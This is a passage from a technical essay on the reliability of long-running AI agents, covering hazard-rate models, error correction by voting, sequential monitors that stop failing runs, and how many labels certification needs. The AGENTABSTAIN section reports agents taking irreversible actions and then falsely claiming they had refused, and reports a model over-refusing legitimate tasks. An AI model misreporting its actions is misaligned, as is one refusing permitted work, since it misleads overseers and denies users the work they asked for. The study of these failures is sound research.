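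Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon, where a constant hazard predicts about a third, but Ord considered the difference within the noise. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

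In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

> P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here t is the task length and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. The fitted values of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, so Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

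The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 31 seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it can predict a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data don't show which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly at success rates that are hard to measure.

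### How a mix of tasks can look like a falling hazard

A declining curve across many tasks doesn't show that the hazard declines *within* any of them. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.5% per step, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 5%. The last column below shows the hazard per step that someone would infer from the average success rate, going from one row to the next:

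| Task length | Easy tasks succeed | Hard tasks succeed | Average | Apparent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 95.1% | 59.9% | 77.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 steps | 90.5% | 35.8% | 63.2% | 2.0% |
| 40 steps | 81.8% | 12.9% | 47.3% | 1.4% |
| 80 steps | 67.0% | 1.7% | 34.3% | 0.8% |
| 160 steps | 44.8% | 0.03% | 22.4% | 0.5% |

The apparent hazard falls by four fifths, even though the hazard of each individual task never falls. At short lengths, most failures come from hard tasks. At 160 steps, the agent fails nearly every hard task, so any further drop in the average success rate comes almost entirely from easy tasks, where failures accumulate more slowly.

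Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. METR's log-logistic curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce this curve exactly if β is at most 1. So can a mixture of tasks with Weibull hazards for any k of at least β, even if the hazard rises during every task. Better data on the same curve would therefore not show how the hazard changes within a task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty between tasks and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, a steeper apparent decline than the one Ord had found convincing.

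### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives information that the curve lacks. In the example above, the probability that two runs of the same 20-step task both succeed is the average of 0.905² and 0.358², or 47.3%. This equals the success rate of a single run on 40-step tasks, because with constant hazards two 20-step runs carry the same total risk as one 40-step run.

If the hazard fell during each task, the second half of a 40-step run would be safer than the first. One 40-step run would then succeed more often than two 20-step runs would both succeed, and only a task longer than 40 steps would match the two-run rate. If the hazard rose, the matching task would be shorter than 40 steps. For Weibull hazards, Zhao shows that the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the length of one short run, so the estimate of 1/k is above 1 for falling hazards and below 1 for rising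 ones.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 33 and 20 usable models. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs give no evidence of falling hazards. For the five strongest models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals lay entirely below 1. Two runs of the same task both succeeded about as often as a single run succeeded on a task only 1.2 to 1.35 times as long.

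This evidence for rising hazards is weaker than it looks, because it depends on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task must be independent once the task is fixed. A server fault that ruins several runs at once makes them agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, but some faults could persist across batches.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's choice of which tasks to repeat must not upset this.
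- The success curve across tasks must be log-logistic.
- A two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed one task at two lengths, so its data can't test this.

If the last assumption fails, the same numbers could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. The results from the newer release are also less clear. Three of the five leading models with enough data had intervals below 1, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The release's newest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are well behind the current frontier. Zhao concludes that researchers need to run nested versions of the same task, each repeated several times.

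### Multiplying an agent's own confidence

Multiplying an agent's reported confidence at each step gives an estimate of end-to-end success without using a curve, but the estimate can be wrong in two ways. It is too high if the agent is overconfident. For example, if an agent reports 95% confidence on steps that it gets right 85% of the time, the product over four independent steps is 81%, while the true success rate is 52%. Positive dependence between errors pushes the estimate too low, because more runs are then free of errors.

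Lin and colleagues measured both effects on chains of four questions. When the model answered maths questions in one shared conversation, overconfidence raised the product by about 47 percentage points and dependence lowered it by about 5. The correlation between errors was only 0.09, and there was no clear correlation in the other three conditions, so this experiment provides little evidence about dependence in real agents.

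They found more dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores in up to 50 steps. A step counted as right if it didn't lengthen the shortest remaining plan, according to an expert planning program. For a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the *measured* success rates of the steps gave these results:

| Steps | Product of step success rates | Runs with no wrong step so far |
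|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% |

Some of this dependence comes from unequal difficulty, as in the example of easy and hard tasks. The correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier error was 0.079 overall but fell to 0.035 when Lin and colleagues compared only repeats of the same game.

Here, by contrast, the model's stated confidence in its individual actions was 20 to 30 percentage points too low, which would also push the product down. Its forecast for the whole task went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten. A designer therefore can't assume that multiplied confidences are conservative, or fix them with a standard correction.

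The first wrong step typically came about a third of the way through a run, and the model's average confidence in that action was 86%. A gate that triggers a request for help only when confidence is low would have missed many of these errors. In 60% of the affected runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, which can leave too few to finish the task under a fixed step limit.

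### Before and after the first error

Laboratory tasks can show more precisely why long runs fail. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, got fewer than half of the runs entirely right by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of entirely correct runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

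To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers. When the record was correct, the smaller models still became less accurate by turn 100, apparently because the conversation had grown long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this. But when the record contained wrong answers, all of these models, including the largest, made more new mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

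These two causes affect an end-to-end bound differently. When accuracy falls even though the record is correct, the hazard rises and more runs fail. Self-conditioning starts only after an error, when the run has already failed unless something corrects the error. It makes recovery harder and adds to the positive dependence between errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in coding and tool-use tasks, error rates also rise after an error. It recommends using a hazard that depends on the run's history instead of assuming that steps are independent.

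Average accuracy by position in a run doesn't separate a rising hazard from the effect of earlier errors. Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard. But those averages include steps after the first error, which would lower the later figure even if the hazard were constant.

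Mittal's most agent-like task was to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal one link at a time. The nine models were mostly old ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Three of the stronger ones did as follows:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

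If the hazard were constant, Qwen's 87% at eight links would imply 76% at 16. Its actual rate was 13%, so a forecast based only on shorter chains would have been far too high. Mittal nevertheless found that a constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

The paper's projections to longer tasks are unreliable. Mittal starts from a mean per-step success rate of 0.61 and reports 42% success at eight steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Getting 42% at eight steps would take a per-step rate of 0.90, and getting 24% at 100 would take 0.986, so no single rate produces both figures. An average over strong and weak combinations of model and task could fall this slowly, as with the mix of easy and hard tasks, but it wouldn't describe any particular agent.

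### Measurements on newer models

Reasoning lets models complete much longer runs. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's chance of error was the same at every step, it made roughly one error in 9,800 steps. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most agent work.

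*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 tasks that are a better guide to current agents. The agent works in a computer terminal and receives each task in segments, with later segments depending on what earlier ones changed. A run stops at the first segment the agent fails, so the share of attempted segments it passes is 1 minus its average hazard per segment. A hypothetical agent that passes 90% of the segments it attempts would complete 53% of six-segment tasks. None of the six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed half of the tasks.

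Huang and colleagues also show that the T in the formula is hard to define. They gave the agent 734 tasks from existing datasets, told it the turn limit, and stopped it there. Of the computer-generated tasks that could be solved, 94% needed no more than three turns, because the agent could put many commands into one script. The number of turns an agent takes without a limit mostly reflects its habits. Two agents can therefore have different hazards per turn and be equally reliable on the task.

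The software around a model can also affect how much its scores fall on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event triggers the next. Scores fell as the number of stages grew. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, but its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These are quality scores, so they can't be converted into a hazard.

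### Correcting errors by voting

A system can avoid compounding errors if it catches them before they reach the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk version without a mistake, though the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

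MAKER works as follows:

1. It splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model receives only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by d votes, then carries out that move. Meyerson and colleagues used d = 3.

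Suppose each sample is independently right with probability r, and all wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

> rᵈ / (rᵈ + (1−r)ᵈ).

A model that is wrong once in 1,000 samples would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves without voting. If the chosen answer to each move must lead by two votes, the whole run succeeds about 35% of the time, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even a model that is wrong 10% of the time would need a lead of eight for a 95% chance of a perfect run.

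The formula depends on the right answer being the most common one at *every* step. If a step misleads the model so that only 40% of samples are right, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse, so one such step would ruin most runs. Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem. Some moves had much higher error rates than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

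The puzzle also made the steps easy to check. Every position has one right move under the given strategy, so the program can compare votes exactly. The researchers knew the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose d before the full run. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting on their adding task, where each vote was a complete answer covering many steps.

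Most of the invoice agent's decisions are less suited to voting. Voting might help it read a blurred invoice number, but would do little if two suppliers had similar names and the mailbox contained a misleading message, because every sample would be based on the same message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore advises designers to count independent sources of evidence rather than votes.

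Asking another model to check the steps is also unreliable in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the step at which a run first went wrong. The best result was 63% on short scientific runs but only 27% on long software engineering runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps of it in 49%. That might be enough for debugging afterwards, but a gate has to stop the wrong step before the agent acts on it.

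### From measurements to a guarantee

Measured failure rates can rule out a design before anyone calibrates it. Suppose an agent's tasks resemble those of Huang and colleagues, and it fails 55% of them. If the owner wants at most 10% of accepted runs to be wrong, a gate on the finished result must withhold at least half of all runs, by the abstention floor for whole runs. Measurements of where first errors occur can also help a designer divide an error budget, as long as the final calibration uses fresh data.

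Predicting failure rates for longer tasks is much riskier. Suppose 10% of an agent's ten-step runs fail. Three models fit that overall rate but predict different failure rates for 20-step runs: 19% with a constant hazard, 15% with a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and 34% with a Weibull curve with k = 2.

A guarantee for 20-step runs therefore requires labelled 20-step runs. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen runs fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 7%, regardless of the hazard at each step. This limit applies to the tested agent on the same mix of tasks. A public benchmark can't provide the limit for the invoice agent because the benchmark's tasks are not exchangeable with the company's invoices.

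## Checking a run repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

Stopping a failing run before it does damage requires checking it while it is under way. But a check can also stop a run that would have succeeded, and these false alarms accumulate just as requests for help do. With 20 independent checks and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, a monitor stops 64% of good runs.

If each of 20 checks has a 0.25% false-alarm rate, the union bound keeps the total false-alarm rate to at most 5%, but each check then catches few failing runs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and failing runs score half a standard deviation worse at every step. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate catches a failing run 13% of the time, while a check with a 0.25% rate catches one only 1% of the time. Together, the 20 stricter checks catch about 19% of failing runs.

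These checks lose information because they test each score separately. Several slightly bad scores in one run are more suspicious than one, so a better monitor accumulates evidence over the run.

### Evidence as a running ratio

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a sequential test, a statistical test built for repeated looks at growing data. It relies on a verifier, a model that scores the run so far after each step. The test compares how likely those scores are in failing and successful runs:

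> Mₜ = P(scores up to step t, if the run fails) / P(scores up to step t, if the run succeeds)

The ratio Mₜ starts at 1. If the owner tolerates false alarms in a share α of successful runs, the monitor raises an alarm once Mₜ reaches 1/α. For α = 5%, this threshold is 20.

For example, suppose the invoice agent's verifier only answers "low" or "high". It answers "low" at 20% of steps in successful runs and 50% in failing ones, regardless of its earlier answers. Each "low" then multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each "high" by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. One run might go like this:

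| Step | Score | Running ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.63 |
| 2 | Low | 1.6 |
| 3 | Low | 3.9 |
| 4 | High | 2.4 |
| 5 | Low | 6.1 |
| 6 | Low | 15.3 |
| 7 | Low | 38.1 (alarm) |

The odds of failure depend on how common failures are as well as on the ratio, so a ratio of 38 doesn't mean odds of 38 to 1. If 10% of all runs fail, this run has about an 81% chance of failing.

### Why false alarms stay bounded

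The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the run will fail. In successful runs, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. In the example, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.

This also holds when scores depend on earlier ones. Given the scores so far, let p₀(s) and p₁(s) be the probabilities that the next score is s in failing and successful runs. In a successful run, s occurs with probability p₁(s) and multiplies the ratio by p₀(s)/p₁(s). The average multiplier is therefore the sum of p₀(s) over all possible scores, which is 1. A process is called a test martingale if it starts at 1, never goes below zero, and its expected next value, given the scores so far, equals its current value.

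Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns fairness into a limit on false alarms. For runs with a maximum length, the proof is short:

1. Let the gambler stop when the ratio reaches 1/α, or at the end of the run if it never does.
2. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable, so the gambler's final money averages 1 over successful runs.
3. Every run with an alarm contributes at least 1/α to that average, and no run contributes less than zero. So 1 ≥ P(alarm) × 1/α.

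> P(the ratio ever reaches 1/α, if the run succeeds) ≤ α.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the monitor can check after every step without dividing α among the checks. In the low/high example, the alarm stops about 1.5% of successful ten-step runs and 45% of failing ones. In the bell-curve example, it catches about half of failing runs within 20 steps, compared with 19% for the separate checks.

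### What estimation adds

The two probabilities in the ratio are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a simple classifier for each step, trained on labelled runs to predict success from the scores so far. The estimated ratio is the predicted odds of failure divided by the overall odds of failure. If 20% of runs fail overall and the classifier gives this run a 50% chance of failing, the odds have risen from 1/4 to 1, so the ratio is 4.

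Bets based on estimated ratios may not be fair, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the limit. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold on separate labelled runs. It records the highest ratio in each *successful* run and picks a threshold that few of those values exceed, with a margin for sampling error. This is run-level calibration on the worst step again, and the guarantee is calibration-conditional:

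> With probability at least 1−δ over calibration draws, the monitor stops at most a fraction α of successful runs.

A poor estimate of the ratio can make the monitor miss more failures, but it doesn't break this guarantee. With α and δ both at 5%, the method can raise an alarm only if it has at least 59 successful calibration runs.

This step is needed even when the verifier is well calibrated. In an example equivalent to one from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier accurately gives 99,000 of 100,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance would cut off 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded.

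### How well it works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three of question answering, using two tool-calling agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. In the main tests they calibrated on 20% of the data and repeated the split 50 times. E-valuator kept average false alarms within the limit on all six datasets. These are the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with a limit of 40%:

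| Monitor | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, stop below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville's threshold with a randomised last step | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows differ in false alarms as well as detection, so the table doesn't show how much of E-valuator's advantage comes from the ratio itself. Most offices would find it hard to accept a monitor that stops 31% of successful runs. The verifiers were weak, which limits any monitor built on them. On the six datasets, they ranked a successful run above a failing one 59% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

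The savings from early stopping were small. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as much and kept 84% of the correct answers. The baselines that threshold the verifier's score used more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on the need for a ratio. In its experiments, a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score caught wrong maths answers and harmful replies about as well as E-valuator, and raised alarms earlier. The paper measures delay only on the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor could look slow because it also catches failures that show up late. E-valuator with the plain 1/α threshold also exceeded its false-alarm limit for one model, at limits of 5%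 and 10%, which is consistent with estimation error.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between these monitors. With a false alarm rate near 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers when they used scores from a dedicated maths verifier, but only about half when they used the model's own token probabilities.

Other designs let the threshold vary during the run. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a robot's successful runs to set a separate threshold for each time step. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reads a model's internal activations at several checkpoints and controls the share of successful runs that pass every checkpoint. It compares three ways of dividing the allowed false alarms among the checkpoints.

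### Limiting missed failures

All these guarantees protect successful runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets every one of them, and lets every failure through.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, provide a real example. Their monitor learns rules about an agent's behaviour, such as repeating an action that has already failed, and accumulates evidence through a betting process like the one above. They tested it on 120 software-repair runs by a small coding agent, 22 of which would have succeeded without the monitor:

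| Rate | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: successful runs that the monitor stopped | 3 of 22 | 14% |
| Missed failures: failing runs that it let through | 69 of 98 | 70% |
| Errors among the runs it let through | 69 of 88 | 78% |

The monitor saved 34% of the tokens, which may be worth losing three good runs. But it only slightly reduced the share of finished runs that were wrong, which would have been 82% without it. With only 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

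To limit missed failures instead, Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the two hypotheses, so that the test starts by assuming the run will fail and uses the inverted ratio, 1/Mₜ. If the owner accepts missing a share β of failing runs, the monitor clears a run once 1/Mₜ reaches 1/β. The same proof shows that the monitor clears at most a share β of failing runs. A person has to review every run that finishes without being cleared.

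Clearance can be slow. With β = 5% in the low/high example, a run needs at least seven "high" scores. Only about 40% of successful runs would get clearance within ten steps, so people would have to review the other 60%.

Schirmer and colleagues write that sequential tests such as E-valuator can't guarantee a limit on missed failures, which is true of E-valuator's alarm but not of the swapped test. The swapped test guarantees a limit by changing the default from "continue unless there is an alarm" to "withhold unless there is clearance". Schirmer and colleagues keep the alarm and calibrate its threshold on failing runs so that few of them pass without an alarm. In their maths test, this kept missed failures at the chosen level but caused many false alarms when that level was low.

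The error rate among accepted runs also depends on how often the agent fails, so a limit on the share of failures missed isn't enough to determine it. Suppose a monitor stops 5% of successful runs and misses 20% of failing ones. If 100 of 1,000 runs would fail, the monitor accepts 20 failing runs and 855 successful ones, so 2.3% of accepted runs are wrong. If 500 would fail, it accepts 100 failing runs and 475 successful ones, and the error rate is 17%.

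### An alarm has to arrive in time

Even a correct alarm is of little use if it comes after the damage is done. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The other models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer releases have since overtaken all of them.

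In 115 of the runs where the agent should have held back (2.6%), it took the critical action and then said it had refused. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. GPT-5.1 did this in 10% of such runs on tasks that involved changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a passenger's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A reviewer who read only the final message could mistake these runs for proper refusals, so the benchmark also checks the log of tool calls.

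Some of the tasks show a warning sign only in the result of a tool call, such as a confidentiality notice in a file. Liu and colleagues compared the moment it appeared with what the agent did:

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back correctly | 62.6% |
| The warning appeared, and the agent went ahead anyway | 27.6% |
| The warning never appeared | 8.6% |
| The agent acted before the warning appeared | 1.2% |

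In about three quarters of the failures, then, the evidence was available before the agent went ahead, and a separate monitor could have used it. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in a third of them, the agents detected an error but never corrected it.

Telling agents to be careful helped some models and hurt others. A strict instruction to check the request and refuse if anything was wrong raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40% to 63% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59% to 51% because it refused too many tasks it should have done.

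A monitor that accumulates evidence needs several steps to raise an alarm, so the alarm may come too late. In the low/high example, the earliest possible alarm comes after four "low" scores in a row. Suppose the invoice agent sends the payment at step 6. The run in the earlier table had a ratio of only 6.1 before that step, so its alarm at step 7 would have come too late to stop the payment. Overall, the monitor catches 45% of failing runs within ten steps but only 19% before the payment.

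The useful measure is therefore the share of failing runs that the monitor stops *before* the harmful step. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on missed failures by each point in a run, which suits this purpose. But in their experiment the monitor could not intervene before step 50, so it would not have prevented an earlier mistake.

If the invoice owner required clearance before any payment, a person would have to review every payment in the low/high example, because no run there can get clearance in five steps. A better option is a separate gate that examines the proposed payment before the agent sends it. If the agent makes only one payment per run, the gate makes only one decision, and the owner can calibrate the gate on labelled wrong payments to limit how many get through. The running monitor can still stop hopeless runs early to save computing time.

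## How many labels a long task requires

Every threshold and error limit described so far relies on correct answers from people. The number of answers needed depends mainly on whether the owner checks each step separately or each run as a whole. The examples below use a longer, 20-step version of the invoice agent, whose owner again tolerates errors in 10% of runs.

### The smallest usable calibration set

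The conformal threshold, the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of n calibration scores, exists only if (n+1)(1−α) is at most n. This rearranges to

> n ≥ 1/α − 1.

If the owner splits the 10% error budget equally over 20 separate gates, each gate gets 0.5% and needs at least 199 examples. A single run-level threshold needs nine runs. The 20 gates can share the same 199 runs, but someone has to label all 20 steps in each run, which is 3,980 labels, compared with 180 for the run-level threshold.

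At these minimum sizes, the threshold is very cautious because it equals the worst score of any right answer in the calibration set. One odd invoice or labelling mistake can make the gate ask almost every time. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes the same effect in forecasting, where splitting a 5% budget over 20 time steps pushes each step to the 99.75% quantile and produces large, often uninformative intervals.

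In the earlier model of a step with two possible answers, a gate with a 0.5% budget and unlimited labeled examples asks in 45% of cases. With 199 labeled examples, it asks in about 50% of cases on average, and in nine out of ten calibration draws the rate is between 32% and 70%.

A cautious calibration procedure can still produce an unsafe gate, because the miss rate depends on which runs are drawn for calibration. With nine calibration runs, the run-level threshold misses in 10% of new runs on average, but the rate is above 10% for 39% of calibration draws and above 28% for 5% of them.

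According to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), the usual advice of about 1,000 calibration examples assumes an error budget of α = 10%, where coverage stays within two points of its target in about 96% of calibration draws. That precision depends on having 99 calibration scores above the threshold. At α = 0.5%, 1,000 examples leave only four scores above it, and the true miss rate typically falls between 0.2% and 0.9%. Matching the relative precision achieved at 10% would take about 20,000 examples per gate.

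*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a large dataset can become too small when a designer calibrates separately for different regions of the input. Calibrating separately for each step has the same effect.

### Certifying an error rate when nothing fails

Setting a threshold is one use of labels. Another is to certify a finished system, which means showing with a stated confidence that its error rate is below a limit. The cheapest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If the true error rate is p, then n independent checks all come out right with probability (1−p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% whenever p exceeds the limit, so

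> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p), or roughly 3/p.

Twenty-nine runs without a failure are enough to support a 10% limit on the failure rate of whole runs, because a system that failed in 10% of runs would have a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of completing all 29. Checking every step of those runs, at 20 steps each, takes 580 step labels.

Certifying the steps separately is far more expensive. Each of the 20 steps now has a limit of 0.5%. The confidence has to be split as well, because any of the 20 certificates could be wrong, so each gets a failure probability of 5%/20 = 0.25%. The formula then requires 1,196 correct labels per step, or 23,920 in total. The table shows how the two approaches grow with the length of the task:

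| Steps | Labels per step, certified separately | Total step labels, separately | Runs, certified directly | Total step labels, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 228 | 1,140 | 29 | 145 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 | 29 | 290 |
| 20 | 1,196 | 23,920 | 29 | 580 |
| 50 | 3,451 | 172,550 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 7,598 | 759,800 | 29 | 2,900 |

For T steps, an end-to-end limit of ε and a permitted failure probability of δ, the totals are approximately

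> separately: (T²/ε) × ln(T/δ)
>
> directly: (T/ε) × ln(1/δ).

Both have one factor of T because there are T steps to label. The second factor of T appears because each separate limit is T times stricter, and the T inside the logarithm comes from splitting the confidence.

If the 23,920 labels came from 1,196 complete runs, the owner would do better to ignore the separate certificates. If none of those runs failed, the owner could certify an end-to-end error rate of at most 0.25%, one-fortieth of the limit they asked for.

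The formula also gives the smallest calibration set for a calibration-conditional guarantee. When the threshold is the highest of n scores, the deployed gate's miss rate exceeds α with probability (1−α)ⁿ. At α = 0.1, an owner who wants 95% confidence that their deployed run-level gate has a miss rate of at most 10% therefore needs 29 runs to set its threshold, instead of nine.

### When pooling steps closes the gap

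The owner rarely needs a separate certificate for each step. The failure rate is at most the average number of errors per run, by the counting argument behind the union bound, so it is enough to show that the *average* error rate over the 20 steps is below 0.5%.

To do this, the owner can label one randomly chosen step from each of 598 independent runs. If all 598 steps are correct, the owner can be 95% confident that the average step error rate is below 0.5% and that at most 10% of runs fail. This holds even if some steps are much harder than others. Direct certification takes a similar number of labels, 580, but the agent has to complete only 29 runs instead of 598. The saving may be smaller than the label count suggests, because a person who checks step 14 may have to read the previous 13 first.

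Pooling also works for setting thresholds if all the steps share one threshold. One randomly chosen step from each of 199 labelled correct runs is enough to limit the average miss rate to 0.5%. But the owner learns nothing about any particular step, so one step could account for the whole 10%.

Even fewer labels are needed if the 20 decisions are unrelated cases, such as 20 separate invoices. Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse the chance that one calibration set covers every case in such a batch. If all the cases are exchangeable and the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, all 20 new cases pass when the highest of the n + 20 scores belongs to the calibration set. The probability of this is n/(n+20), which reaches 90% at n = 180.

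Tolerating one miss in the batch reduces the requirement to 43 examples. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024) develops methods for guarantees of this kind, which can be informative even when the calibration set is smaller than the batch. In an agent's run, though, one miss may ruin the result.

### Why 580 steps are not 580 independent labels

Steps in the same run share a document and a conversation, and they often share the same mistake. Suppose one supplier record in twenty is corrupt and makes the agent wrong at all 20 steps of a run. The error rate per step is then 5%. A sample of 29 runs has a 23% chance of containing no corrupt record, in which case the owner sees 580 correct steps. An owner who treats those steps as independent would conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.52% of steps go wrong, about a tenth of the true rate.

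The certificate for whole runs is still correct here, because 5% of runs fail and 29 clean runs only certify a limit of 10%. But the step figure can be wrong if the owner uses it for other tasks. For a five-step task on the same records, it would give a limit of 2.6% failed runs, when 5% would fail.

The earlier formula for effective votes gives a rough idea of the loss. If errors at any two steps have a correlation of 0.3, the 20 steps of a run carry about as much information on the average error rate as three independent labels.

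Repeated random splits of one dataset create the same problem. Li calibrated the network-security pipeline on five random samples from a fixed pool of traffic and tested each version on the rest. For server attacks, the five test sets had 3,500 items each, but all 17,500 results came from the same 4,000 pieces of traffic. Pooling the results would have made the error limits look much more certain than they were. Li instead calculated a 99% confidence limit for each split and used the union bound to get 95% confidence in all five limits together.

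### What outcome labels can calibrate

An outcome label records only whether a run's final result is correct. Outcome labels are sufficient to certify the agent as it stands, and 29 of them replace the 580 step labels. The owner must then define failure by the final result, so a run that recovers from a wrong step counts as a success, as does one that reaches the right result by luck.

Outcome labels can also calibrate a rule that withholds a whole run. The program records the agent's lowest confidence in any action it took, and the owner chooses a cutoff below which a person takes over the whole task. Changing the cutoff doesn't change what the agent did in the recorded runs, so their labels remain valid.

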